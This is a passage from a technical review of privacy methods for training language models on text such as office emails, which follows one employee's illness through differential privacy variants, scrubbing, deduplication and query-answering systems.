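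This covers a name that the software misses once, though Lai and colleagues write that it covers every case of misidentification. Suppose the software finds "Jane Doe" in seven sentences and misses her in three. The seven sentences count as one entity and the other three as three more, so the group formula gives her up to 4ε. Different spellings also add entities, since "Jane Doe", "Jane" and "J. Doe" count as three. This is still a large improvement, because Jane's ε now grows with the number of spellings and misses instead of the number of emails.

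However, the guarantee covers only the sentences that contain the name. If an email reads "Jane Doe is away on Thursdays. It's the MS treatment again", removing her name deletes the first sentence but leaves the second. The twenty categories of entity include sums of money and book titles but not illnesses, so "MS" would not count as sensitive. An email that calls her "my manager" stays in both of the datasets the guarantee compares.

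Lai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on three text collections, one of which contained 14,040 news sentences assigned to 946 users. At ε = 0.2, perplexity (lower is better) was 29.2 when they protected people's names, compared with 30.2 for user-level protection, 38.3 when they masked sensitive entities, and 27.1 with no protection. At ε = 0.185, the gap between name protection and user-level protection was wider, with perplexities of 35.1 and 52.0.

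These results are surprisingly good for such a demanding guarantee. Removing one name can change the contribution of every user in the round, so the formula scales the noise to all of them. With about 47 users per round, the noise in each coordinate is roughly 120 times the most that one user can contribute, compared with 2.5 times for user-level training at the same setting. It is hard to see how nearly fifty times as much noise could produce a better model. Lai and colleagues also divide each update by the number of entities, which they present as a way to add less noise, but this shrinks what the model learns by the same factor, and a model that hardly changes keeps the quality it started with.

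The starting point therefore matters, but the paper describes it ambiguously, saying that the private methods "are applied on the noiseless model". If that means they started from a model already fine-tuned on the same sentences without noise, the guarantee would not cover those sentences. The experiments measured ε and usefulness but included no extraction attack that could settle the question. The definition therefore looks more valuable than the evidence that these methods meet it.

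### A list of secrets

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the name-tagging software with a list, in which the developer names each secret and the training examples that contain it. The method is meant for a company that trains a model on its own files, such as a trading firm whose teams keep their algorithms secret from one another. Neighbouring datasets differ in all the examples that contain one secret, but only in the parts that concern it.

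This definition could cover Jane completely. If the company lists "Jane's diagnosis" as a secret and identifies the ten emails, the guarantee covers them together, no matter how many colleagues wrote them. That includes emails that call her "my manager" or only hint at her illness.

The guarantee is also easier to interpret than ε. For each secret, the developer sets two probabilities, p and r. If an attacker's best guess has at most a probability p of being right before the model's release, it has at most a probability r of being right afterwards. For Jane's illness, the company might choose p = 0.1% and r = 1%, and accept a much larger r for a routine file that would do little harm if it leaked.

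Protecting a secret that occurs often takes more noise, so the developer wants to limit how often each secret enters training. Ganesh and colleagues use linear programming to give each example a weight that determines how likely it is to enter a batch. This cut the noise about eightfold and the model's test loss by about 7.5% compared with running DP-SGD on the whole dataset.

The company still has to write the list. Ganesh and colleagues call this perhaps the most challenging part of using their definition, and they did not test any way of doing it, since nobody can publish a dataset of real secrets. For software, they suggest using imports and edit histories. A file that imports a secret algorithm probably contains the secret too, and the edit history shows who worked on a sensitive project. Office gossip has no such records. Like fixed-graph privacy, the guarantee treats the list as public,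 so it does not hide that Jane has a secret.

Ganesh and colleagues justify the weaker protection by arguing that the company training the model also owns the data and can decide how much risk to accept. They contrast this with a hospital, whose patients have privacy concerns of their own. Jane's employer owns the emails, but she would suffer if her diagnosis leaked, so her position is closer to the patient's.

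### One element of one person's data

An earlier definition, from *Element Level Differential Privacy* (Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht, 2019), deals with repetition by a single author. The paper gives the example of a student who doesn't want parents or teachers to know whether he has ever sent a curse word, however many times he has sent it. The developer divides all possible data into groups called elements, such as individual words or website domains. Neighbouring datasets differ in everything one user has contributed to one element.

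If someone sends "Hello!" in 50 text messages, protecting each message separately at ε protects the fact that they use the phrase only at 50ε, while element-level privacy protects it at ε. Element-level privacy does not hide whether the person took part at all, but Asi and colleagues consider this acceptable because having a phone is rarely sensitive.

For Jane, an element could be "remarks about Jane's health". If one colleague wrote thirty such emails, a single guarantee of ε would cover them all. But the definition covers changes to only one user's data at a time, so if ten colleagues each wrote one email, Jane's guarantee would be 10ε.

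### Noise only for marked tokens

Most tokens in an email reveal nothing sensitive, so protecting all of them reduces accuracy unnecessarily. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021), the developer supplies a rule, called the policy function, that marks each token as private or public. Neighbouring datasets differ in the private tokens of one record. Replacing "My ID is 123" with "My ID is 456" produces a neighbour, but changing "Hello there" to "Hi there" doesn't, because neither greeting contains a private token.

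"Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling" introduces a training method that splits each passage into public and private stretches, then trains normally on the public ones and uses DP-SGD on the private ones. The method is for recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next. Since that summary could carry information about a private token into the next public stretch, the method also clips the summary and adds noise to it.

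In a test on Wikipedia articles, only digits were marked as private, and they made up 2.8% of the tokens. Perplexity was 61 without privacy, 306 with ordinary DP-SGD at ε = 4.89, and 160 with the selective method at ε = 4.91. In simulated customer-service conversations, where 18.3% of tokens were private, the improvement was much smaller, from 11.8 with ordinary DP-SGD to 10.4 with the selective method. The selective method helps less as more of the text becomes sensitive.

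In 2021 Shi and colleagues treated the ε of a selective privacy guarantee as comparable to the ε of an ordinary one. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (Shi, Shea and colleagues, 2022) corrects this, saying that nobody can tell whether a selective guarantee at ε = 1 is stronger than an ordinary one at ε = 2. The selective guarantee covers only the marked tokens and puts no limit on what the model learns from the rest.

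For Jane, this is weaker than record-level protection because the model trains normally on whatever the rule leaves unmarked, such as "her legs have been bad since the scan". It is no stronger in any other respect, and the guarantee for all ten emails is still 10ε. Saha and Sinha's (2025) survey, *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, lists the need to know in advance which items are private as a challenge and describes the cost as prohibitive for large datasets.

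More recent definitions have improved the mathematics, but their unit is still the single record. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) uses a simulator, a technique from cryptography, to define what it means to insert or delete only the protected part of a record. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) describes the basic version as one in which datasets differ in "the sensitive attributes of a single record". If Jane's diagnosis appears in ten records, changing one of them would leave it in the other nine.

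### Fine-tuning twice

*Just Fine-tune Twice* extends selective privacy to transformer models. The first step masks the sensitive tokens and fine-tunes the model on the masked text without noise. The second step fine-tunes it again on the original text using DP-SGD. If the masking is perfect, the first step reveals nothing about the sensitive tokens, and the selective guarantee for the whole procedure has the same ε as the second step.

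Shi and colleagues used spaCy to mask text at four levels. Two levels mask named entities, and the other two also mask words by their grammatical role. The table shows what each level does to a sentence from the divorce example by Brown and colleagues, and how well GPT-2 then predicted Wikipedia text. GPT-2's perplexity was 20.5 without privacy and 27.1 with ordinary DP-SGD at ε = 2.58.

| What the software masks | Tokens masked | The sentence after masking | Perplexity after step one | Perplexity after step two |
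|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, organisations, dates, places | 11.3% | Did you hear ___ is getting divorced? | 22.5 | 21.9 |
| All 18 kinds of named entity | 16.4% | Did you hear ___ is getting divorced? | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Also pronouns, subjects and objects | 34.8% | Did ___ hear ___ is getting divorced? | 37.9 | 25.6 |
| Also verbs | 45.0% | Did ___ ___ ___ is getting ___? | 54.3 | 27.2 |

The second step had ε = 2.58 in the first three rows and 1.96 in the last. Even with a third of the tokens masked, the model did better than one trained with ordinary DP-SGD. But masking only named entities leaves Bob's question about the custody of the children unmasked, so the first step trains on it without noise. The setting that masks verbs removes "divorced" because the software mistook the adjective for a verb.

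The lightest masking would turn one of the emails about Jane into "___ is off on ___ for her MS treatment". The model could learn from the first step that someone in the company has MS, but not who. This protection fails if the software misses her name, because the first step adds no noise to hide the connection between her name and her illness.

Shi and colleagues deal with missed tokens by adding a little noise to the first step too. They checked small samples by hand and concluded that the software had probably found 96% to 98% of the sensitive tokens in the Wikipedia articles, but 63% to 97% of those in customer-service conversations. They then treated the miss rate as a sampling rate, so that rare misses would need little noise. With this noise, perplexity on the Wikipedia articles was 25.2 at an estimated ε of 2.7 to 2.9, still better than with DP-SGD.

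The estimate assumes that misses are spread evenly across batches. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true, and that software that misses a secret once will probably miss it every time it appears. They recommend removing duplicates first, but that would not help with ten differently worded emails that all use the same nickname.

One experiment tested repeated misses by planting an ID number ten times in the training text and setting the software to ignore it. Without noise in the first step, the model memorised the number. With light noise, the number stayed well hidden, even though the model had trained on all ten copies. The result is encouraging, although an illness is much easier to guess than an ID number.

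### Giving sensitive tokens more weight

The second step of that method is slow because it uses DP-SGD. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* describes a method, ATDP, that replaces this step with a much shorter one. The same kind of software marks the sensitive tokens. These tokens and very common function words keep a weight of 1 in each record's loss, while all other tokens get a weight of about 0.2. ATDP then runs DP-SGD with a lot of noise for only a few passes through the data.

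The table gives results for the smaller GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The fourth column shows the planted ID number's rank among the million possible six-digit numbers. A higher number means better protection, and a random guess would average 500,000.

| Training | Perplexity | Computing time (GPU-hours) | Rank of the planted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 20.5 | 0.3 | 3,800 |
| Masked text only | 24.7 | 0.3 | 21,000 |
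| Masked text, then DP-SGD | 23.5 | 20.3 | 144,000 |
| Masked text, then ATDP | 22.6 | 1.3 | 216,000 |
| DP-SGD | 27.1 | 20 | 390,000 |

ATDP took over 90% less computing time than the other two-step method and hid the number slightly better. The comparison favours ATDP in one way, because the test assumed that the software had marked the number correctly during the ATDP stage, whereas the software had missed it in the row for masked text only.

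The paper's explanation is less convincing than its result. According to the paper, the noise falls mainly on the parameters that store sensitive content, but the algorithm adds the same noise to every parameter. The weights only change what the model learns from each record. Sensitive tokens keep their full weight, so they take up a larger share of the gradient that remains after clipping. If a fact recurs across Jane's emails, this could even bring them closer to the worst case for group privacy, because more of each email's effect would point in the same direction. The planted number probably faded because the noise was large and the training was short.

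ATDP's formal guarantee uses the ordinary record-level definition, so at ε = 2.58 the ten emails about Jane have a joint ε of 25.8. The 2.58 for one record covers only the stages that add noise. When ATDP follows ordinary fine-tuning on masked text, the model has already learned without any limit from the unmasked part of every record, so the whole procedure doesn't satisfy the record-level definition.

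To check the marking software, people review 1% of the sentences in each pass, and the program also sends those sentences to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sending them would give an outside company some of the text that the method is meant to protect.

### Changing the words before training

Another family of methods adds noise to the text instead of changing the training algorithm. For example, whoever holds an email replaces its words at random before passing it on, so the people who train the model never see the original. This is a form of local differential privacy, in which each contributor adds the noise and nobody has to trust a central collector.

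The usual mechanism has three steps. It looks up the word's embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. It adds random noise to those numbers, and it outputs whichever word lies nearest to the result. The guarantee depends on how far apart two words are. For any words w and w′ at distance d(w, w′), and any output word y,

Pr[M(w) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(w, w′)) · Pr[M(w′) = y].

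Metric differential privacy makes words with similar meanings hard to tell apart, while words with very different meanings may remain easy to distinguish. In the master's thesis *Selective Metric Differential Privacy for Language Models*, Maratkhan (2023) applied the mechanism only to words marked by a policy function, in this case digits. GPT-2 fine-tuned on the altered Wikipedia text had a perplexity of 25.1 at ε = 29, compared with 27.2 when the mechanism altered all words and 22.6 when it altered none. A planted ID number was about equally hard to recover under both private versions.

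An ε of 29 is very large. For two words at a distance of 1, it lets the probability of the same output differ by a factor of e^29, about four trillion. To keep the text useful, Maratkhan's mechanism also leaves a word unchanged if the embedding has no entry for it. The vocabulary has 2.2 million entries, but a rare surname could still be missing and appear unchanged in the output.

The privacy budgets of the words in a document add up. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a 14-word sentence, which has a total budget of 14 if each word gets ε = 1. The paper's experiments set the total in proportion to average length. Trustpilot reviews, which average 52 words, had totals of 5.2, 52 or 260, and the longer Yelp reviews had totals of 18.7, 187 or 935.

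They then tested whether dividing the same total privacy budget differently gives better results. They combined five ways of splitting a text into words and phrases with six ways of dividing the budget among them, across two collections and three budget totals, for 180 combinations in all. Some of the budget rules added more noise to words that a language model or keyword program rated as important. They measured usefulness by how well the altered reviews kept their sentiment and meaning. They measured privacy by counting the personal identifiers that survived and testing whether an attacker could infer the author's identity or gender.

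How the text was divided and how the privacy budget was shared both made a statistically significant difference, and sharing the budget evenly rarely gave the best result. Dividing the text by grammar and sharing the budget according to a language model's attention scores gave the best average balance of usefulness and privacy. But the gains were small. The best combination scored 0.236, while the best and worst ways of sharing the budget differed by about 0.03, and the size of the total budget mattered far more.

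The average score also improved as protection weakened, which Meisenbacher and colleagues find odd. They suspect that usefulness may dominate the score, so a mechanism that barely changes the text can look like a good compromise. Their inference attacks also target the reviewer, so the results are little evidence about the privacy of a relative whose illness the reviewer describes.

The document budget isn't Jane's total budget either. It covers one email in which every word could change, while the evidence of her illness may be one word in one colleague's email and a whole sentence in another's. Her total budget depends on how many words across all ten emails would have been different if she were well, and nobody knows that number. If it is one word per email, her total is the sum of the ten word budgets, each multiplied by the distance between "MS" and its replacement.

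Altering all words has an advantage over the selective methods because nobody has to identify Jane or mark the sensitive passages. Her name may change too, which would separate it from the illness. But the mechanism adds fresh noise each time a word occurs, so ten emails give an attacker ten chances to see the two together. Suppose each word has a 40% chance of staying unchanged. Her name and "MS" would then have a 16% chance of both surviving in a given email, but an 83% chance of both surviving in at least one of the ten. They would have a 49% chance of surviving together at least twice, and a pair that recurs stands out from random replacements.

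The replacements can also be revealing. The mechanism favours words with similar meanings, so "MS" is more likely to become the name of another illness than an unrelated word. Someone who reads an email that names the wrong disease can still learn that Jane is ill.

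## Removing personal data before training and controlling answers afterwards

A company can also keep one email as its unit of privacy but delete repeated passages or blank out names before training, or answer questions from a database instead of releasing a model. How much this helps Jane Doe depends mostly on whether ten emails about her still count as ten separate records afterwards.

### Deleting repeated passages

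Suppose ten colleagues forward the same email about Jane, and the company trains on all ten copies at ε = 2. By group privacy, her ε for the ten copies together is 20. If the company first deletes nine copies, a step called deduplication, her ε is 2, the same as for anyone mentioned once. Deduplication doesn't weaken the guarantee for other people as long as the program compares whole emails, because adding or removing one email then changes the cleaned collection by at most one email.

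Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that repetition makes training text easier to extract from models trained without differential privacy. The models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. They also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples of output from each, they found 1,427,212 different passages copied from the training data for the first model and 68,090 for the second, about a twentieth as many. Deduplication doesn't make models worse at predicting text.

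Duplicate pages had already been removed from C4 before the study, but many passages still recurred in otherwise different pages. Deleting these passages removes more repeated text than deleting whole copies, but it complicates the privacy proof. If a program keeps a passage in the first email where it finds it and deletes it from the second, removing the first email from the dataset would put the passage back into the second. One email then affects two training records, and an email that shares passages with many others could affect many.

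Kandpal and colleagues recommend deduplication even for models trained with differential privacy, since copies can add up to a large effect. But they counted only exact matches, and they call finding paraphrases a challenging open problem. "Jane Doe is off on Thursdays for her MS treatment" is about a dozen tokens long, far below the 50-token minimum, and the other nine emails don't repeat it. Deduplication would help her mainly with quoted replies, such as an answer from her manager that contains the whole message in which she explained her illness. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also warns that the method isn't enough to remove bank passwords and medical records, because one copy always stays.

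### Blanking out names

Scrubbing can blank out a name in ten emails as easily as in one, but only where the software finds it.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. The table shows how many of the most sensitive details each detector missed. These details include health information, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

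| Detector | What it is | Most sensitive details missed |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (Microsoft) | search patterns plus a name tagger | 93% |
| GLiNER | small multilingual tagging model | 58% |
| Privacy Filter (OpenAI) | tagging model released in 2026 | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | general language model | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general language model | 23% |

The general language models also found far more of the partial mentions, such as "J. Smith". Claude found 84%, GPT-4.1 78% and Presidio 2%. These figures probably overstate how much the tools would miss in ordinary English text, since only about one record in 25 was in English and the average record held 24 personal details. But Presidio also failed on real tutoring transcripts. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio missed 159 names and removed text that wasn't personal data from 65% of the messages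 it altered. Language models don't always succeed either, and *RedactionBench* (2026) found that small ones tuned for redaction did worse than taggers that were even smaller.

The best result on real documents comes from California, where prosecutors must make their first charging decision from police reports without names, race or skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a redaction program they built around GPT-4.1. They ran it on 1,067 reports, used the stronger GPT-5.5 to look for details it had missed, and corrected GPT-5.5's mistakes with human checks. After redaction, 3.3% of the reports still contained any of the forbidden details, compared with 98.2% before. bc2 also did better than leading open-source redaction programs, including one that OpenAI released in April 2026. Careful testing seems to matter as much as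 the choice of model, because fixing the errors found in testing had cut bc2's failure rate by nearly 80%.

Even a 3.3% miss rate is high for someone who appears in many documents. If Jane's name had a 3.3% chance of remaining in each of the ten emails, and the misses were independent, there would be a 29% chance that it remained in at least one.

### What scrubbing and private training each leave behind

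Record-level protection works best when the software misses only one email, so the two methods combine well. If the software finds 93% of mentions, the best rate in the test that Lukas and colleagues cite, there is an 85% chance that at most one of the ten emails keeps Jane's name. If so, by the theorem, the chance that the model names her one-in-a-thousand illness is below 1% at ε = 2. At 77%, the worst rate, the chance of at most one miss is only 29%. These figures again assume independent misses, which is unlikely for an unusual nickname.

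Private training also protects details that taggers aren't designed to detect, such as an odd turn of phrase or the fact that a particular email was in the data. In the GPT-2 experiments, membership inference still worked well after scrubbing alone. But scrubbing removes a name that recurs in hundreds of records, which private training at common values of ε isn't guaranteed to hide.

Neither covers "my manager is off on Thursdays for MS treatment" if several people write it, because it contains no name and the fact recurs. Walia and colleagues measured a similar problem by testing how well a model could guess an arrested person's race from a redacted report. When bc2 also removed places and more physical descriptions than the law requires, it eliminated only 43.1% of the clues that legal redaction had left. Jane's colleagues know her working days, so they would need fewer clues to recognise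 her than a stranger would need to guess someone's race.

### Counting people instead of emails

Deduplication and scrubbing are meant to remove Jane's mentions, whereas PIMENTO, a system Sadia and colleagues presented in September 2026, gathers them in one place. Existing software first reads the text collection and fills a relational database, a set of tables linked by identification numbers. Jane's company might have one table of employees and another of illnesses, and ten emails about her MS should produce a single entry. An analyst then asks a question in plain English. A language model translates it into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and PIMENTO adds noise to the answer.

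Counting employees instead of emails fixes the noisy count that exposed Jane. She changes the count of employees with MS by one instead of ten, however many colleagues wrote about her, so at ε = 1 an attacker's best guess about whether she has MS is right only about 70% of the time.

PIMENTO's neighbouring datasets differ in one row of a private table, so the guarantee covers a whole person only if the query uses a table with one row per person. Suppose a company counts sick notes and Jane has six. A query that links notes to employees needs enough noise to hide all six, because deleting Jane's row from the employee table removes them all from the count. A query that reads only the table of notes needs less noise but hides only one note at a time.

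A query's sensitivity is the most that one row can change its answer, and the noise grows with it. Sadia and colleagues noticed that a question can often be translated correctly into several queries with very different sensitivities. To count the patients to whom cardiologists prescribed a drug, a query can link prescriptions directly to doctors, but one cardiologist may have written hundreds. Another query can go through medication orders and hospital visits, and may link each visit to only a few orders. In their benchmark, the sensitivities of correct translations of the same question differed by a median factor of 10.5.

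PIMENTO searches for the translation that needs the least noise. Choosing between candidates by running them on the real database would reveal something about the data, so PIMENTO builds an artificial copy with differential privacy, at ε = 1.6 in the experiments, and tries them there. It groups the candidates that return the same answer, takes the largest group as most likely correct, and runs that group's least sensitive query on the real data at ε = 1. The total ε for one question is 2.6. If the company reuses the copy, each further question adds 1, whereas people can prompt a trained model without limit at no extra ε.

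On 886 test questions, PIMENTO found a query that was both correct and the least sensitive in 75.3% of cases, compared with 49.1% when the same language model translated the question directly. About 18% of PIMENTO's queries gave a wrong result. These errors are a problem for the analyst but don't weaken privacy, because the noise is matched to whatever query actually runs. The method only handles counts, so it could count the employees who need cover on Thursdays but couldn't draft the email arranging it.

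### Turning written policies into access rules

Some people should get exact answers. A colleague who arranges cover for Jane may need to know her working days, but a customer does not. PIMENTO translates a written privacy policy into SQL rules based on contextual integrity, the theory that whether information may be shared depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a hospital policy might let a senior doctor share a diagnosis with a trainee if the doctor supervises the trainee and the trainee belongs to the patient's care team. PIMENTO turns this policy into queries that look up who supervises whom, who is on which team, and where the diagnoses are. When a trainee asks a question, the database applies these rules mechanically. The language model only translates the policy, and people can inspect the resulting rules before anyone uses the system.

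Sadia and colleagues tested this on three American privacy laws, covering health, consumer and children's data. They compared each translation with handwritten rules using F1, a score from 0 to 100% that combines how many of the rules' elements the system got right with how many it missed. The translations scored 68.0% for health, 71.2% for consumer data and 89.7% for children's data. The researchers then counted how often the final answers revealed something the policy forbids.

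| Method | Health | Consumer | Children's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the text, no policy | 88.7% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Language model also reads the policy | 18.0% | 52.3% | 44.3% |
| Another model filters the text first | 6.7% | 38.9% | 7.4% |
| PIMENTO | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The worst translation produced no leaks, probably because PIMENTO releases an exact answer only if some rule permits it, so a missing permission leads to a refusal. The leak rate doesn't count refusals of legitimate questions, and with an F1 of 68% there may be many.

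### Contextual differential privacy

The two parts of PIMENTO also work together. If a researcher may already see some patients' records, hiding those records from that researcher wastes noise. Contextual differential privacy therefore adds a condition to the definition of neighbouring datasets. Write A_c(D) for the information in database D that the policy lets a particular person see for a particular purpose, c. Two databases are neighbours only if they differ in one row, as before, and

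A_c(D) = A_c(D′).

Sadia and colleagues give an example with three patients whose removal would change an answer by 10, 6 and 2. Ordinary differential privacy needs enough noise to hide a change of 10. If the researcher may see the first two patients' records, neighbouring databases can differ only in the third, and enough noise to hide a change of 2 will do. This reduction disappears if neighbouring databases may also differ by an added row, because a new patient could change the answer by 12 and the policy doesn't cover patients who aren't in the database yet. Some databases have constraints that limit such additions, which restores part of the reduction.

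In the experiments, making 90% of the people's records visible reduced the noise by 56% for the consumer data, 40% for the health data and 11% for the children's data. But the policies in the benchmark didn't create such cases, so the experimenters granted the access artificially. The guarantee also depends on who asks. It doesn't limit how much an answer depends on the records that the researcher may see, so if the researcher publishes the answer, those patients lose part of their protection against everyone else.

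### How well software can build the database

All of these guarantees assume a finished database. Sadia and colleagues treat extraction from text as a solved problem, citing scores over 95% for existing systems. That figure comes from *SQUiD* (Sadia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from the same group, and it appears to be the share of rows recovered. On average, only 71% to 75% of the values ended up in the right column, and only 39% to 51% did on the hardest texts, which included mental-health data.

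*Beyond Tables* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test on documents averaging about 43,000 tokens. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of 75. It scored 82 where it had to work out whom a pronoun or description referred to, and 79 where names were ambiguous. Links between people and things were harder to extract than facts about one person, even when the models received a correct list of everyone involved.

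Language models wrote the documents for both tests from existing databases, as they did for PIMENTO's policy benchmark. Office emails are probably messier, because people don't write them to fit a database.

For Jane, the kind of error matters more than the score. If the software overlooks an email, the count becomes less accurate, but she isn't exposed because the email adds nothing to the database. In scrubbing, an overlooked name stays in the training data. The dangerous mistake in PIMENTO is splitting one person into several. If the software files Jane as "Jane Doe", "J. Doe" and "the day-shift manager", she has three rows, and her ε for the count is three times the stated one. A wrong link can also make the access rules give the wrong result, for instance by placing her on a team whose supervisor is allowed to see her diagnosis.

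### Secrets about the whole collection

Differential privacy doesn't hide secrets that depend on many people's records. Suppose 3,000 of the company's 10,000 emails discuss a planned closure, and the company wants to share the collection without revealing how common the topic is. At ε = 1, the noise rarely changes a count by more than 3, so the published percentage would usually be within about 0.03 percentage points of 30%.

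*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026), introduced in September, deliberately changes the share. The data holder lists the attributes that matter, such as topic and sentiment, and a program uses similar public text to construct many possible mixtures of them. It finds the mixtures closest to the real one and picks one of these at random. A language model then rewrites the private texts to match it, reusing relevant snippets from the originals. The method changes other attributes along with the secret one because an attacker could otherwise infer the share from attributes that tend to occur with it.

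The guarantee limits how much the release can improve an attacker's chance of guessing the exact share. It assumes that the rewriting follows instructions perfectly and that writing style reveals nothing about content. Let r be the number of possible mixtures divided by the number of close ones from which the program picks. With one attribute, the release can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most r. This maximum grows quickly with more attributes. Wang and colleagues tested tweets on five political topics, each with its own mixture of stances and sentiments. The program makes 11 random choices for these tweets, so the maximum is r^11, or 2,048 at r = 2. An attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance beforehand could then reach about 20%. At r = 3, the bound on that attacker's chance exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts it.

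The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. The attacker had a language model label every released tweet, then counted the labels. As r fell from 12 to 2, the attacker's average error rose from about 1 percentage point to about 10, while a combined score for the usefulness of the text fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Two methods for generating artificial text with differential privacy, at ε between 1 and 4, left the attacker's error low at every setting.

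QuanText would do little to protect Jane, because its guarantee covers proportions and the snippets it reuses could include her name. If illness were one of the listed attributes, the rewriting might also give her a different illness.
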